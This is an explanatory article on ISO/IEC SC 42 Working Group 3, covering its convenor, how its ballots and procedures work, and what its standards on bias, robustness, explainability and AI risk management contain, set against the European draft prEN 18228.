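# The convenor and standards of SC 42 Working Group 3 on AI trustworthiness

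## The working group, its convenor and what a convenor decides

Working Group 3 (WG 3) drafts international standards on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence, covering bias, robustness, explainability, human oversight and risk. It belongs to SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. David Filip, an expert from the Irish national body, has convened WG 3 since it began in October 2018, and the current term runs from 2025 to 2027. A convenor runs a working group's meetings and reports on its projects to the parent committee. National bodies vote on whether a draft becomes a standard.

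ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) covers most of industry, and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) covers electrical and electronic technology. Computing falls under both, so they have a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, which has numbered subcommittees. One of these, SC 42, grew out of a resolution at JTC 1's Vladivostok plenary and first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's (2024) published history. Its members are national bodies, such as NSAI for Ireland and ANSI for the United States, and each country has one vote. ANSI also runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

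The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write AI standards together in their own committee, JTC 21. A harmonised standard is a European standard that they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

### Documents and stages

WG 3 writes technical reports (TRs), technical specifications (TSs) and International Standards. A technical report surveys a subject and sets no requirements. The group's first three projects, in 2018, were all technical reports. A technical specification may contain requirements and suits a subject that is not yet ready for an International Standard. SC 42 can start a technical report by resolution, but a technical specification or an International Standard needs a formal proposal ballot.

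The Directives, the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), set the stages of a project. An idea may start as a preliminary work item, which lapses if it has not become a proposal within 24 months. SC 42's voting members then vote on the proposal, normally over twelve weeks. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of the countries in favour must commit experts to the work. Those experts write a working draft. Once they agree on it, SC 42 circulates a committee draft for eight to sixteen weeks of comment. An International Standard then goes through an enquiry draft and a final draft before publication, and every national body, including those outside SC 42, may vote on both drafts. A project lapses if it has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, unless the committee's manager obtains a single extension of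 up to a year.

As ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced, this edition of the rules took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements. SC 42 held its 2024 votes under the previous edition.

### Filip's terms and career

SC 42 started in April 2018 with one working group and three study groups, and Filip convened the study group on trustworthiness, SG 2. In October 2018, in Sunnyvale, California, SC 42 accepted SG 2's report on robustness and created WG 3, which inherited SG 2's unfinished study items. Filip became WG 3's convenor, and SC 42 reconfirmed him in October 2021.

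The SC 42 plenary in Versailles approved Filip's present term as convenor in October 2024, in Resolution 346. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records no objections to it and no abstentions. The same plenary chose new convenors for WG 1 and WG 4. WG 2 and WG 5 already had new ones, so Filip was the only one of the five groups' first convenors still in post. The officer list in ISO/IEC JTC 1's history names two former WG 3 secretaries and no former convenor.

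SC 42 planned two plenaries for 2026, in Salerno in April and in Sydney in October. The major appointments listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary, 4 – 8 May 2026* (2026) include nobody at SC 42. This is only weak evidence that the convenor has not changed, because SC 42 appoints its own convenors. The Versailles appointment holds until the end of 2027 unless SC 42 decides otherwise.

Ireland also supplies the group's secretary. Aditya Mohan held that post in late 2024, and Barry Smith and Noleen Campbell, also of NSAI, held it before him. The project editors, who maintain the text of individual documents, come from further afield:

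- Orit Levin (United States) edited the overview of trustworthiness.
- Adam Leon Smith (United Kingdom) edits the work on bias.
- Arnault Ioualalen (France) edits the series on the robustness of neural networks.
- Peter Deussen (Germany) edited the guidance on risk management.
- Jaeho Lee (Korea) edits the document on explainability, Rania Wazir (Austria) the one on transparency and Takashi Egawa (Japan) the one on human oversight.

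Filip received a doctorate in analytic philosophy from Masaryk University in 2004. He came to standards through localisation, which is the adaptation of text and software to other languages. At Moravia, a translation company, he oversaw research and change projects. He was secretary and an editor of the committee responsible for XLIFF, a file format for moving text between translation tools. He also co-chaired and edited ITS 2.0, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for marking up content for translation.

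Many biographies still describe Filip as a research fellow at the ADAPT Centre in Dublin, which was correct when he became convenor of WG 3 but is now out of date. His speaker biography at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, says he ran standardisation work at Moravia, then the University of Limerick, then ADAPT at Trinity College Dublin, before joining the Chinese technology company Huawei in January 2021 as its JTC 1 strategist. It gives his title as Senior Director of Standards and Industry Development, but the page is undated, so that title may have changed. If the January 2021 date is right, SC 42 has renewed his appointment twice since he joined Huawei.

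According to the same biography, Filip chairs Ireland's national committee on AI at NSAI and heads the country's delegations to SC 42 and JTC 21.

### What the post allows

Under the Directives, a working group operates by consensus, which ISO/IEC define as requiring the resolution of substantial objections. The group makes recommendations rather than binding decisions, and the convenor takes them to the parent committee. The convenor must act in a "purely international capacity", which means setting aside any national position. ISO's guide for convenors, available from the Norwegian body Standard Norge, adds the everyday duties of treating all experts' views equally, keeping projects to their target dates, and suggesting when work should advance or stop.

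The convenor may invite a guest expert to at most two meetings and may report inactive experts, whom ISO or IEC can then remove. After consulting the experts, the convenor may also propose skipping the committee stage, but the SC 42 chair makes the final decision. The person in charge of a project, rather than the convenor, normally leads the group's discussion of it.

| Role | Who appoints | Term | What the role decides |
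|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor of WG 3 | SC 42, after an open call for candidates | Up to three years, renewable without limit | Runs meetings, looks for consensus, passes recommendations to SC 42 |
| Project editor | SC 42 | One project | Edits the text on the group's instructions |
| Chair of SC 42 | JTC 1, by two-thirds vote, on the secretariat's nomination | Up to six years at first, nine at most | Runs SC 42's meetings and takes procedural decisions on drafts; has no vote |
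| National body | Member in its own right | None | Casts the country's vote and appoints experts |

The convenor has few formal powers, but the role also involves judgement, which the table cannot capture. The group does not vote, so somebody has to say when it has agreed, and in practice that tends to be the convenor. The convenor also has a large say in which items get time on the agenda, and one who has served since 2018 will know the procedures better than most of the experts in the room. This gives the convenor real influence over what reaches SC 42 and in what condition, but not over the vote that follows.

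### Two ballots

The reliability project went ahead even though three large members opposed it. It began at the Seoul plenary in April 2024, where SC 42 followed a WG 3 recommendation and registered the subject as a preliminary work item under C. Anantaram of India (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The group held five teleconferences over the summer and brought a finished proposal for a technical specification to Versailles in October. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to launching the ballot, and Brazil, Germany and Luxembourg abstained. SC 42 launched it anyway, and the proposal became ISO/IEC TS 25570.

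WG 3 made a recommendation, the member countries chose to hold a ballot, and the ballot then put the proposal to them again. This sequence does not support the view that the convenor pushed the project past its opponents. Under the present rules, the decision to hold a ballot takes a simple majority, while approval in the ballot takes two-thirds plus the commitment of experts, so a country that loses the first vote has another chance to stop the work. The objections also do not appear to be aimed at WG 3. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to launch six proposal ballots that week, across several working groups. Five drew at least one objection, and the United Kingdom and the United States objected to four each. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections.

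WG 3's own plans also changed during the week. The opening-session slides in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) listed five proposals that the group expected to send to ballot. By the closing session, only the one on reliability and one for a template to document the ethical implications of an AI application remained. The other three, on watermarking, the governance of human oversight and extending the robustness methods to other kinds of algorithm, needed more work. The group had also planned to close an older preliminary item on ethics, but decided to keep it open until May 2025. If the opening list reflected the convenor's preferences, those preferences had little influence on the outcome.

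The second ballot concerned risk management for generative AI. The proposal came from WG 3's roadmapping group, which David Wotton and Harm Ellens co-convened. SC 42 voted on it by correspondence, with 23 in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions. Filip reported this as a 79.3% mandate, which is the official figure because the rules exclude abstentions. As a share of all 40 replies, support was 57.5%.

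That result came from a vote to launch the proposal ballot, one step before the approval of a project, though people sometimes describe it as the approval itself. If every country had voted the same way again, the proposal would have cleared the two-thirds threshold of 20 votes out of 29. It would still have needed five countries to supply experts, which a convenor cannot do for them.

### Workload and employers

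WG 3's work is limited mainly by expert time. By October 2024 the group had published ten documents, had nine more in development and was exploring six preliminary items. Filip counted 41 teleconferences since the Seoul plenary in April, nearly two a week. Six were on human oversight and six were for the roadmapping group. The third part of the robustness series had only two, because the group cancelled two others for lack of contributions. The report includes the note "need more robust expert engagement", and SC 42's members had already voted to extend the robustness project's timetable to 36 months. A project on AI-enhanced nudging, which came from JTC 21, held its first international meetings under an acting editor, and its timetable was extended from 18 months to 36.

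ISO and IEC do not pay these experts, who either volunteer or take part on their employers' time. A convenor can schedule calls and follow up with the editor, but the group has nothing to discuss unless someone submits text.

This dependence also raises a concern about employers. Filip works for a company that sells AI hardware and software, and a standard on robustness or transparency could affect what its customers and regulators ask for. The same goes for any expert whose employer builds AI systems. A convenor with a commercial interest could favour some projects in the timetable or declare consensus a little early, and neither would show in a voting record. The workload may matter more than these commercial interests. An expert who can follow 41 calls in half a year probably has an employer willing to pay for the hours, which large companies can do more easily than charities or small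 firms. It is hard to check whether WG 3's membership leans towards large companies, because SC 42's resolutions give each officer's country but not their employer.

The neutrality rule does not fully address this concern, because the Directives require a convenor to set aside a national position, but the clause on working groups does not mention a company's position. ISO and IEC rely on other protections, including a mandatory code of conduct for everyone who takes part. Experts act in a personal capacity, and a national body has to appoint each of them. Before a convenor's term ends, SC 42's manager must keep a call for other candidates open for at least six weeks, and the committee then chooses. National bodies can vote a draft down and appeal against a subcommittee's decision.

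These protections should work fairly well against a slanted text, because dozens of countries read the drafts and some object freely, as they did in the Versailles votes. They are weaker against bias in the choice of which documents get written, because countries can't vote on a document that was never drafted. Nothing in the 2024 resolutions or the convenor's report suggests that Filip slanted a decision in Huawei's favour, and the countries that objected to the reliability ballot did not block his reappointment in the same session.

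The rules still constrain a convenor less than a chair in two ways. First, the chair of SC 42 may not serve as a national delegate in the same committee, but the clause on convenors contains no such bar. Filip can therefore present a WG 3 recommendation at a plenary and also head the Irish delegation that votes on it, though Ireland has only one of about forty votes. Second, a chair must leave after nine years, while a convenor can stay for as long as the committee keeps renewing the appointment. By the end of 2027, Filip will have led WG 3 for a little over nine years. JTC 1 has begun to press its subcommittees on this issue, requiring each to file a yearly report on succession planning since the plenary summarised in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *5-9 May 2025, Singapore* (2025).

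## What trustworthiness means in the group's documents

WG 3's definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", comes from ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are. A rejected job applicant is therefore as much a stakeholder in a hiring system as the employer who bought it. Their expectations may differ, and the definition has no rule for ranking them.

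ISO/IEC define verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. An expectation is therefore verifiable only after someone has written it as a requirement. For example, a hospital might buy software for reading scans and expect it to work with an old scanner. If the specification doesn't mention that scanner, the software can pass verification even if it doesn't work with it.

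TR 24028 gives twelve characteristics of trustworthiness as examples: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Which of them matter depends on the product and the sector. The report explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope and sets no scale or pass mark, so a supplier cannot truthfully claim that a system has reached some grade under it.

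Most of the report surveys what can go wrong and what might help. The threats include poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool a model, model theft and leaks of personal data. It also covers bias, unpredictability, opaque reasoning, poor specifications and hardware faults. The mitigations include explanations, points at which a human can step in, bias reduction, privacy protection, functional safety and testing.

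Filip described the dangers in similar terms in 2019, while still at the ADAPT Centre. He said in ISO's *It's all about trust* that people fear AI "for the wrong reasons". He thought a malicious machine was a smaller problem than an opaque system making a decision that a person should have checked. TR 24028 has the same emphasis, and none of its headings on threats is about a system that pursues aims its operators did not intend.

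ISO/IEC define trust separately, as a stakeholder's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. Trust in this sense is a fact about people, who can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. TR 24028 says that trust among non-technical people may rest on a "subjective pedagogical explanation" of what a system does, without objective verification of its performance. Filip said in the interview that "We can never guarantee user trust". In his view, standards can analyse the aspects of trustworthiness and recommend good practice.

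The technical report TR 24368 gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns without advocating any particular set of values, according to the scope reproduced by the standards retailer iTeh Standards. TS 5723, a nine-page specification published by ISO/IEC in 2022, gives a general definition of trustworthiness for systems and services of every kind. It came from JTC 1 rather than SC 42.

### Bias and fairness

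ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), defines bias more neutrally than everyday speech does, as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. A classifier needs bias in this sense, because one that treated all inputs alike would give them all the same label. The problem is unwanted bias, which can lead to unfair results.

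The report does not define fairness, on the grounds that views of it vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. It does show that bias is different from unfairness. A university that favours applicants with relevant qualifications is biased but may be perfectly fair. A policy of rejecting everybody is unbiased, but would seem unfair to qualified applicants.

Unwanted bias can come from people's thinking, from data or from engineering decisions, and biased thinking often causes the other two. Data can also introduce bias without human prejudice, for instance when faulty sensor readings end up in the training set. In an ISO/IEC example of an engineering decision, a developer replaces exact heights with "tall", "average" and "short", using cut-offs that put most men in one category and most women in another. A model can also magnify a skew in its training data, so that a dataset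 that is 60% men leads to predictions that are 80% men.

The report gives formulas for four fairness measures that can be used to detect unwanted bias. An invented example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Two groups of 100 people each apply for a job, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect classifier selects exactly the qualified people.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
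|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two shares above | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | Yes |

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. If a classifier selects the same share T of qualified applicants and the same share F of unqualified applicants in both groups, group A's selection rate is 0.5T + 0.5F and group B's is 0.2T + 0.8F, a gap of 0.3 × (T − F). The gap closes only when T equals F, and then the classifier is no better at picking qualified people than random selection. To select 35 people from each group instead, an employer would have to turn away 15 qualified people in group A and accept 15 unqualified people in group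 B.

None of these figures shows whether "qualified" is a sound label. If past managers underrated people in group B, a classifier that matches their judgements perfectly will repeat their mistake and still satisfy equalized odds. ISO/IEC call the choice of measure the main challenge and leave it to whoever assesses the system. European law does not settle the choice either, because the AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness, as *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) points out.

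Three years later, ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), added requirements. (Regression means predicting a number, such as a price.) An organisation that follows it must identify stakeholders throughout development, test on representative data and set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system. Criteria about outputs must be numerical, but the organisation chooses the numbers. One bank could accept a two-point gap in error rates between groups and another a ten-point gap, and both could meet this requirement if they justified their choice in writing. If the system is less accurate for one group, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

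A lender that removes gender from its data cannot check for gender bias, so the final draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2024 also lets lenders keep gender as separate metadata for testing. Its treatments include adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and training continues until it can't. If this succeeds, the first model's predictions satisfy demographic parity, which would reduce accuracy in the hiring example. An engineer who picks this technique therefore also picks demographic parity as the fairness measure, perhaps without noticing.

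### Robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, so the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways to gather evidence about some of them. Part 1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an International Standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The analyst writes the network as a function, states a requirement and runs a tool that yields a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The requirement may be about:

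- stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the inputs change;
- sensitivity, meaning how far the output moves;
- relevance, meaning whether the right inputs drive the output, such as the wheels in a picture of a car;
- reachability, meaning whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can end up in a given state, such as a collision.

A stability proof for a very small network takes one line of algebra. For example, a network might compute f = 2a − b + 0.5 from two inputs and answer "yes" whenever f is positive. At a = b = 1, f is 1.5. If each input can change by up to e in either direction, f is lowest when a falls by e and b rises by e, which gives 2(1 − e) − (1 + e) + 0.5 = 1.5 − 3e. This is positive as long as e is below 0.5, so changing each input by less than 0.5 cannot flip the answer. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

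But the proof holds only around that one point. At a = 0.5 and b = 1, f is 0.5 and the safe margin shrinks to a sixth. ISO/IEC note the same drawback for images, where a proof that a network classifies one photograph of a car the same way after a five-degree rotation does not extend to the next photograph. The proof also doesn't show that "yes" was the right answer, or that real-world disturbances will stay below e. In large networks, exact proofs can take too much computation. Faster methods calculate an outer limit on what the output could be, but if that limit crosses zero, the result is inconclusive, even when the network is stable.

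Part 3 covers statistical methods. It was still a draft in mid-2026, after ISO/IEC closed the enquiry vote on it in April. Under the draft, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), an organisation sets a threshold and then tests the system on disturbed or unusual inputs. The system counts as robust to those inputs if its failure rate or drop in performance stays below the threshold.

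If a system passes 300 independent random trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take around 30,000 trials without a failure.

A failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. The limit also applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise is a difficulty within its intended domain, while Austrian German is outside that domain. Three hundred trials without a failure, all with speakers from Hamburg, would give a buyer in Vienna very little evidence of how well the system would work there.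 Attackers are a further problem because they do not choose inputs at random. The draft describes statistical approaches as "not sound", meaning that they can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist.

### Explainability, transparency and control

TS 6254 (2025) covers explainability and interpretability, and ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) covers transparency. People often use the three words interchangeably. WG 3's roadmapping group used a working page, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, to set definitions from different documents side by side, and a refused loan shows how they differ:

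- Explainability is a system's capacity to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand. The applicant learns that a short credit history counted most.
- Interpretability, in an earlier ISO/IEC report on software testing, is the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. An engineer can follow the calculation from the application to the score.
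- Transparency means that the right people can get appropriate information about the system. The bank tells its regulator where the training data came from and what the system's known limits are.

A bank could be transparent about a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain. According to a note to the definition, an explanation answers "Why?" without arguing that the decision was the best one. The robustness draft refers testers to TS 6254 for techniques that measure how much each part of an input influences the output. It warns that the results are hard to generalise because they apply to one input at a time and depend on subjective human judgement.

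Three other documents complete the set. TS 8200, already published, covers controllability, the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. ISO/IEC 42105, which ISO listed as a final draft in mid-2026, will give guidance on human oversight. The two subjects are closely related, but oversight needs both a means of control, such as a stop button, and a person with the time and knowledge to use it. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of characteristics that developers can use to check that requirements are complete. It places robustness under reliability. The 2023 edition was still in force in mid-2026, and a revision had finished its enquiry vote.

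### What a buyer can learn

A buyer can use TR 24028's survey of characteristics to decide what to ask about a system, but not to establish that the system is trustworthy. A supplier can discuss all twelve characteristics and fail on every one without contradicting the document. The characteristics can also conflict, since disclosing more about a system may weaken its security or somebody's privacy. Because the survey sets no levels or weights, two buyers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

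WG 3 argues in its defence that shared vocabulary has to come first. One stated aim of TR 24028 was to help standards writers find gaps, which is a different task from choosing a product. Olivier Colas of Microsoft, who was also active in SC 42, said in the same ISO article as Filip that standards should first provide a common language and tools for transparency, and can then define risks and ways to manage them.

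The matrix supports this with three definitions of bias from three ISO/IEC reports: favouritism, a systematic difference in treatment, and the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction". Engineers working from different definitions could test the same system and disagree about whether it was biased. The roadmapping group marked TR 24028's definitions as early working versions, now deprecated. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, replaced that report's definition of bias but kept its definition of trustworthiness almost word for word.

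The later documents also support the argument, because the bias survey led to TS 12791 and the robustness overview led to parts 2 and 3. But the process was slow, since WG 3 began in October 2018 and the bias requirements appeared in October 2024. Starting with a survey and an overview made sense for people who write standards, but buyers had little they could put into a contract in the meantime.

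TS 12791 requires suppliers to provide information on aspects of a system that can affect bias, such as the choice of algorithm and bias in data sources, subject to legal limits. Suppliers that withhold any of this information must disclose how much they withheld and justify it. A buyer can include these requirements in a tender and check whether the supplier met them.

### General-purpose models and agents

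WG 3 designed most of these methods for a system with one task. All four fairness measures compare selections with group membership, and three of them also need a known right answer. A chatbot that drafts a reference letter selects nobody, and there is no single correct letter to compare its draft with. TS 12791 applies only to classification and regression. The final draft has one sentence on testing generative AI, which recommends benchmarks and prompts that differ only in a person's demographic group. Such prompts are a sensible test that a recruiter could already use on a chatbot, but one sentence is little coverage for the systems that most people now use. TR 24027's vocabulary suits generative AI better than its formulas do, because its categories of unfair impact include stereotyping and denigration, which can occur in generated text.

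Formal proof is harder to apply to language models. Part 2 requires a domain with clearly defined attributes, such as the size of a face in an image, and these are hard to identify for a model that accepts any text on any subject. Most current language models are also transformers, which use self-attention to weigh the parts of an input against each other. ISO/IEC identify the self-attention layers as the most challenging part to verify.

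Statistical testing should carry over best. The calculation with 300 trials works for any system if the tester can define a failure and sample realistic tasks. Both conditions are harder to meet for agents, which take many actions in a row. Each action changes the situation for the next, so the number of possible sequences grows very quickly, and a dangerous one may never come up in testing. The draft of part 3 recommends statistical assessment of sequences only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and the tester can cover it properly, which rules out an agent that writes code or browses the web.

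SC 42 has begun to fill some of these gaps. In mid-2026 its programme included amendments on generative AI to two basic standards and a specification on the risks of generative AI. It also included early projects on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and on the quality of text-generating systems, but no title in the catalogue mentioned agents. The reliability project that went ahead over three countries' objections in 2024 was a working draft.

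## Two meanings of risk: ISO/IEC 23894 and the European draft

A test can show how often a system fails, but not how much each failure matters or who suffers the consequences, which are questions for risk management. WG 3's standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 23894, treats risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives. A European draft standard, prEN 18228, which JTC 21 is writing to support the AI Act, treats it as the chance that a system will harm somebody.

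Standards define risk differently. In *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022), Peter Deussen of Microsoft, who edited the standard, sorted existing definitions by whether they count good outcomes as well as bad ones, and by whether the risk falls on the organisation or on others. The published standard includes a note that such differences "can often cause confusion".

### The international standard

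ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), a general standard for any kind of risk in any industry. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Suppose a shop installs a chatbot and expects it to cut support costs by 10%. Savings of 2% and 20% would both differ from that expectation, so the possibility of either is part of the risk.

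ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) keeps the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI. Several clauses contain only a sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000, so an organisation needs both documents. ISO has since marked the edition it cites, from 2018, for revision, but a new edition would not automatically change ISO/IEC 23894.

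ISO 31000 has eight principles. Three of them (that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised) get no extra advice for AI. The other five do:

- Inclusive: organisations should talk to varied groups inside and outside, who can help to define fairness criteria and point out where a human should oversee decisions.
- Dynamic: some AI systems keep learning after release, and the laws on AI change often, so the organisation needs ways to spot new risks.
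- Best available information: developers should follow what people later do with their systems, because past data on AI may be thin.
- Human and cultural factors: organisations should look at how a system interacts with existing patterns in society.
- Continual improvement: organisations should watch for previously unknown risks and keep up with research.

The framework covers how an organisation manages AI risk as a whole. Top management should provide resources and name people with the authority to deal with AI risks. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition with the same text, also suggests comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces and considering whether staff will lose expertise as they rely more on AI for decisions.

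The process then applies to particular systems and projects, with consultation throughout:

1. Context. The organisation lists where it develops or uses AI, identifies the stakeholders and the relevant laws, and sets its risk criteria. These include how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how much risk it can bear.
2. Identification. It lists what is of value to itself, to individuals and to society, then looks for sources of risk, possible events, their consequences and any existing controls.
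3. Analysis. It assesses how serious the consequences would be and how likely they are.
4. Evaluation. It compares the results with its criteria to decide where to act.
5. Treatment. It can avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, or share the risk through a contract or insurance. It can also keep the risk after an informed decision, or even increase it to pursue an opportunity.
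6. Monitoring. It checks whether the measures work, and it records and reports the results.

Three annexes add detail. Annex A covers objectives that AI may affect. Deussen listed eleven, including fairness, safety, privacy, maintainability and AI expertise. Annex B covers risk sources, such as a high level of automation, a complex environment or immature technology. A developer might start with fairness from Annex A, then ask whether the system's level of automation threatens it. Annex C gives an example of how the steps fit the stages of a system's life, from conception to retirement.

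All of this is guidance, which any organisation may adapt to its own situation. It contains no requirements, so nobody can properly certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, which WG 1 wrote, does set requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor can certify that system, and ISO has published a standard for the bodies that do the auditing. The certificate covers how the organisation works and does not show that any particular product is safe.

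### The European draft

CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18228 out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its basis as "product-safety-focused risk management". The draft takes its definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which covers safety in standards for medical devices, and its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex.

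The public sample of *AI Risk Management* on the retailer iTeh Standards' site defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these. Interference with a right counts even without financial or other loss, and even if the person affected doesn't know about it.

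The draft is for providers, broadly the organisations that develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This focus seems fairly recent. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the scope was under revision. The Slovenian summary on the retailer's page, which looks like the older scope, still includes effects on organisations and the market.

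A provider following the draft begins with what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The provider then looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and for the situations that would expose people to them. In a hiring tool, the hazard might be a scoring rule that penalises gaps in employment. The hazardous situation arises when someone with such a gap applies, and the harm is a discriminatory rejection. The provider estimates the risk and compares it with its acceptability criteria, the rules it has set for how much risk it can accept.

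If the risk is too high, the provider applies controls in an order of preference that the draft calls a hierarchy of risk control. In product safety, that normally means designing the hazard out if possible, then adding safeguards, and using warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar order. For the hiring tool, the provider would first consider removing the scoring rule, then having a recruiter check rejections, and finally adding a warning to the manual.

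Residual risk is the risk that remains after these controls. The provider evaluates it for each hazard and then for the system as a whole, since several small risks may add up to a large one. The provider also has to keep collecting information after the system is on sale.

The draft requires objective acceptability criteria but sets no acceptable level of risk. It defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Risks to rights are even harder to judge because the draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits some interference. Interference with an absolute right may therefore be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. An annex deals with setting criteria for rights, but the provider still has to choose them.

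| | ISO/IEC 23894 | prEN 18228, May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk means | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Probability and severity of harm |
| Better-than-expected results | Count as part of risk | Do not count as risk |
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Type of content | Guidance | Requirements and guidance |
| Who sets the risk criteria | The organisation | The provider |

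### A faulty hiring tool

Suppose an employer builds its own hiring tool, which penalises career breaks for maternity leave and wrongly rejects 200 women. On average, one of the 200 brings a claim, which costs the employer €50,000. Fixing the tool would cost €80,000.

The employer's expected loss is 200 × 1/200 × €50,000, or €50,000. If it considers only this loss, it leaves the fault in place and saves €30,000 on average. The fix would pay for itself only if more than one in 125 of those rejected brought a claim. If the claims are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody sues and the fault costs the employer nothing. There is also a 26% chance of two or more claims, which would cost at least €100,000, so a cautious employer might pay for the fix anyway, but it would still be considering the 200 women only as people who might sue.

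A product-safety process starts from the probability of harm, not the one-in-200 probability of a claim. Sex discrimination interferes with a fundamental right, so all 200 women have suffered harm in the draft's sense, including those who never learn why the tool rejected them. Because the employer developed the tool for its own use, it is also a provider and would have to assess how serious the harm was and look first at redesigning the tool. The fix costs €400 for each woman rejected, which is small compared with the value of a job.

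The gap is wider if a software company sells the tool and applicants sue the employers who use it. The company's expected loss from claims could then be close to zero, while the harm to applicants would be the same.

Even so, the draft does not guarantee that the employer will fix the tool. The employer could write lax criteria and declare the risk acceptable, although it would then have to defend those criteria, and discrimination law would still apply. The draft's idea of harm is also narrower than it may seem. If the tool had rejected 200 people through random errors, it would be less clear that it had interfered with a fundamental right. Good candidates would still have missed out on jobs, and the employer would have missed the chance to hire them. ISO 31000's definition of risk can cover both losses if avoiding them is among the organisation's objectives.

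### Does ISO/IEC 23894 leave people out?

An employer that ignored the 200 women would be using ISO/IEC 23894 badly. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to identify how AI can affect fairness, privacy, employment and "human rights broadly", and refers to risks to "individuals and societies" as well as to the organisation. The identification step includes what people outside the organisation value. Deussen explained that the standard is about risks to the organisation, and that managing those risks includes considering effects on individuals, society and the environment.

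A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers those effects in more detail. It gives guidance on assessing what a system could do to individuals and societies, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. Deussen edited it too, and the final draft from ISO/IEC has an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 23894. An employer that followed both standards would know about the harm to the 200 women before deciding whether to spend the €80,000.

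The employer could still decide not to, because the advice about people and society says what organisations "should" do, which in ISO usage is a recommendation. The employer also judges the harm against its own objectives and may weigh it against the benefits of faster hiring. A provider that claims to follow prEN 18228 has to determine whether the risk to applicants is acceptable. The two documents therefore still differ in what they measure, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance while prEN 18228 sets requirements. However, ISO/IEC 23894 does consider outsiders, and both documents let organisations set their own limits.

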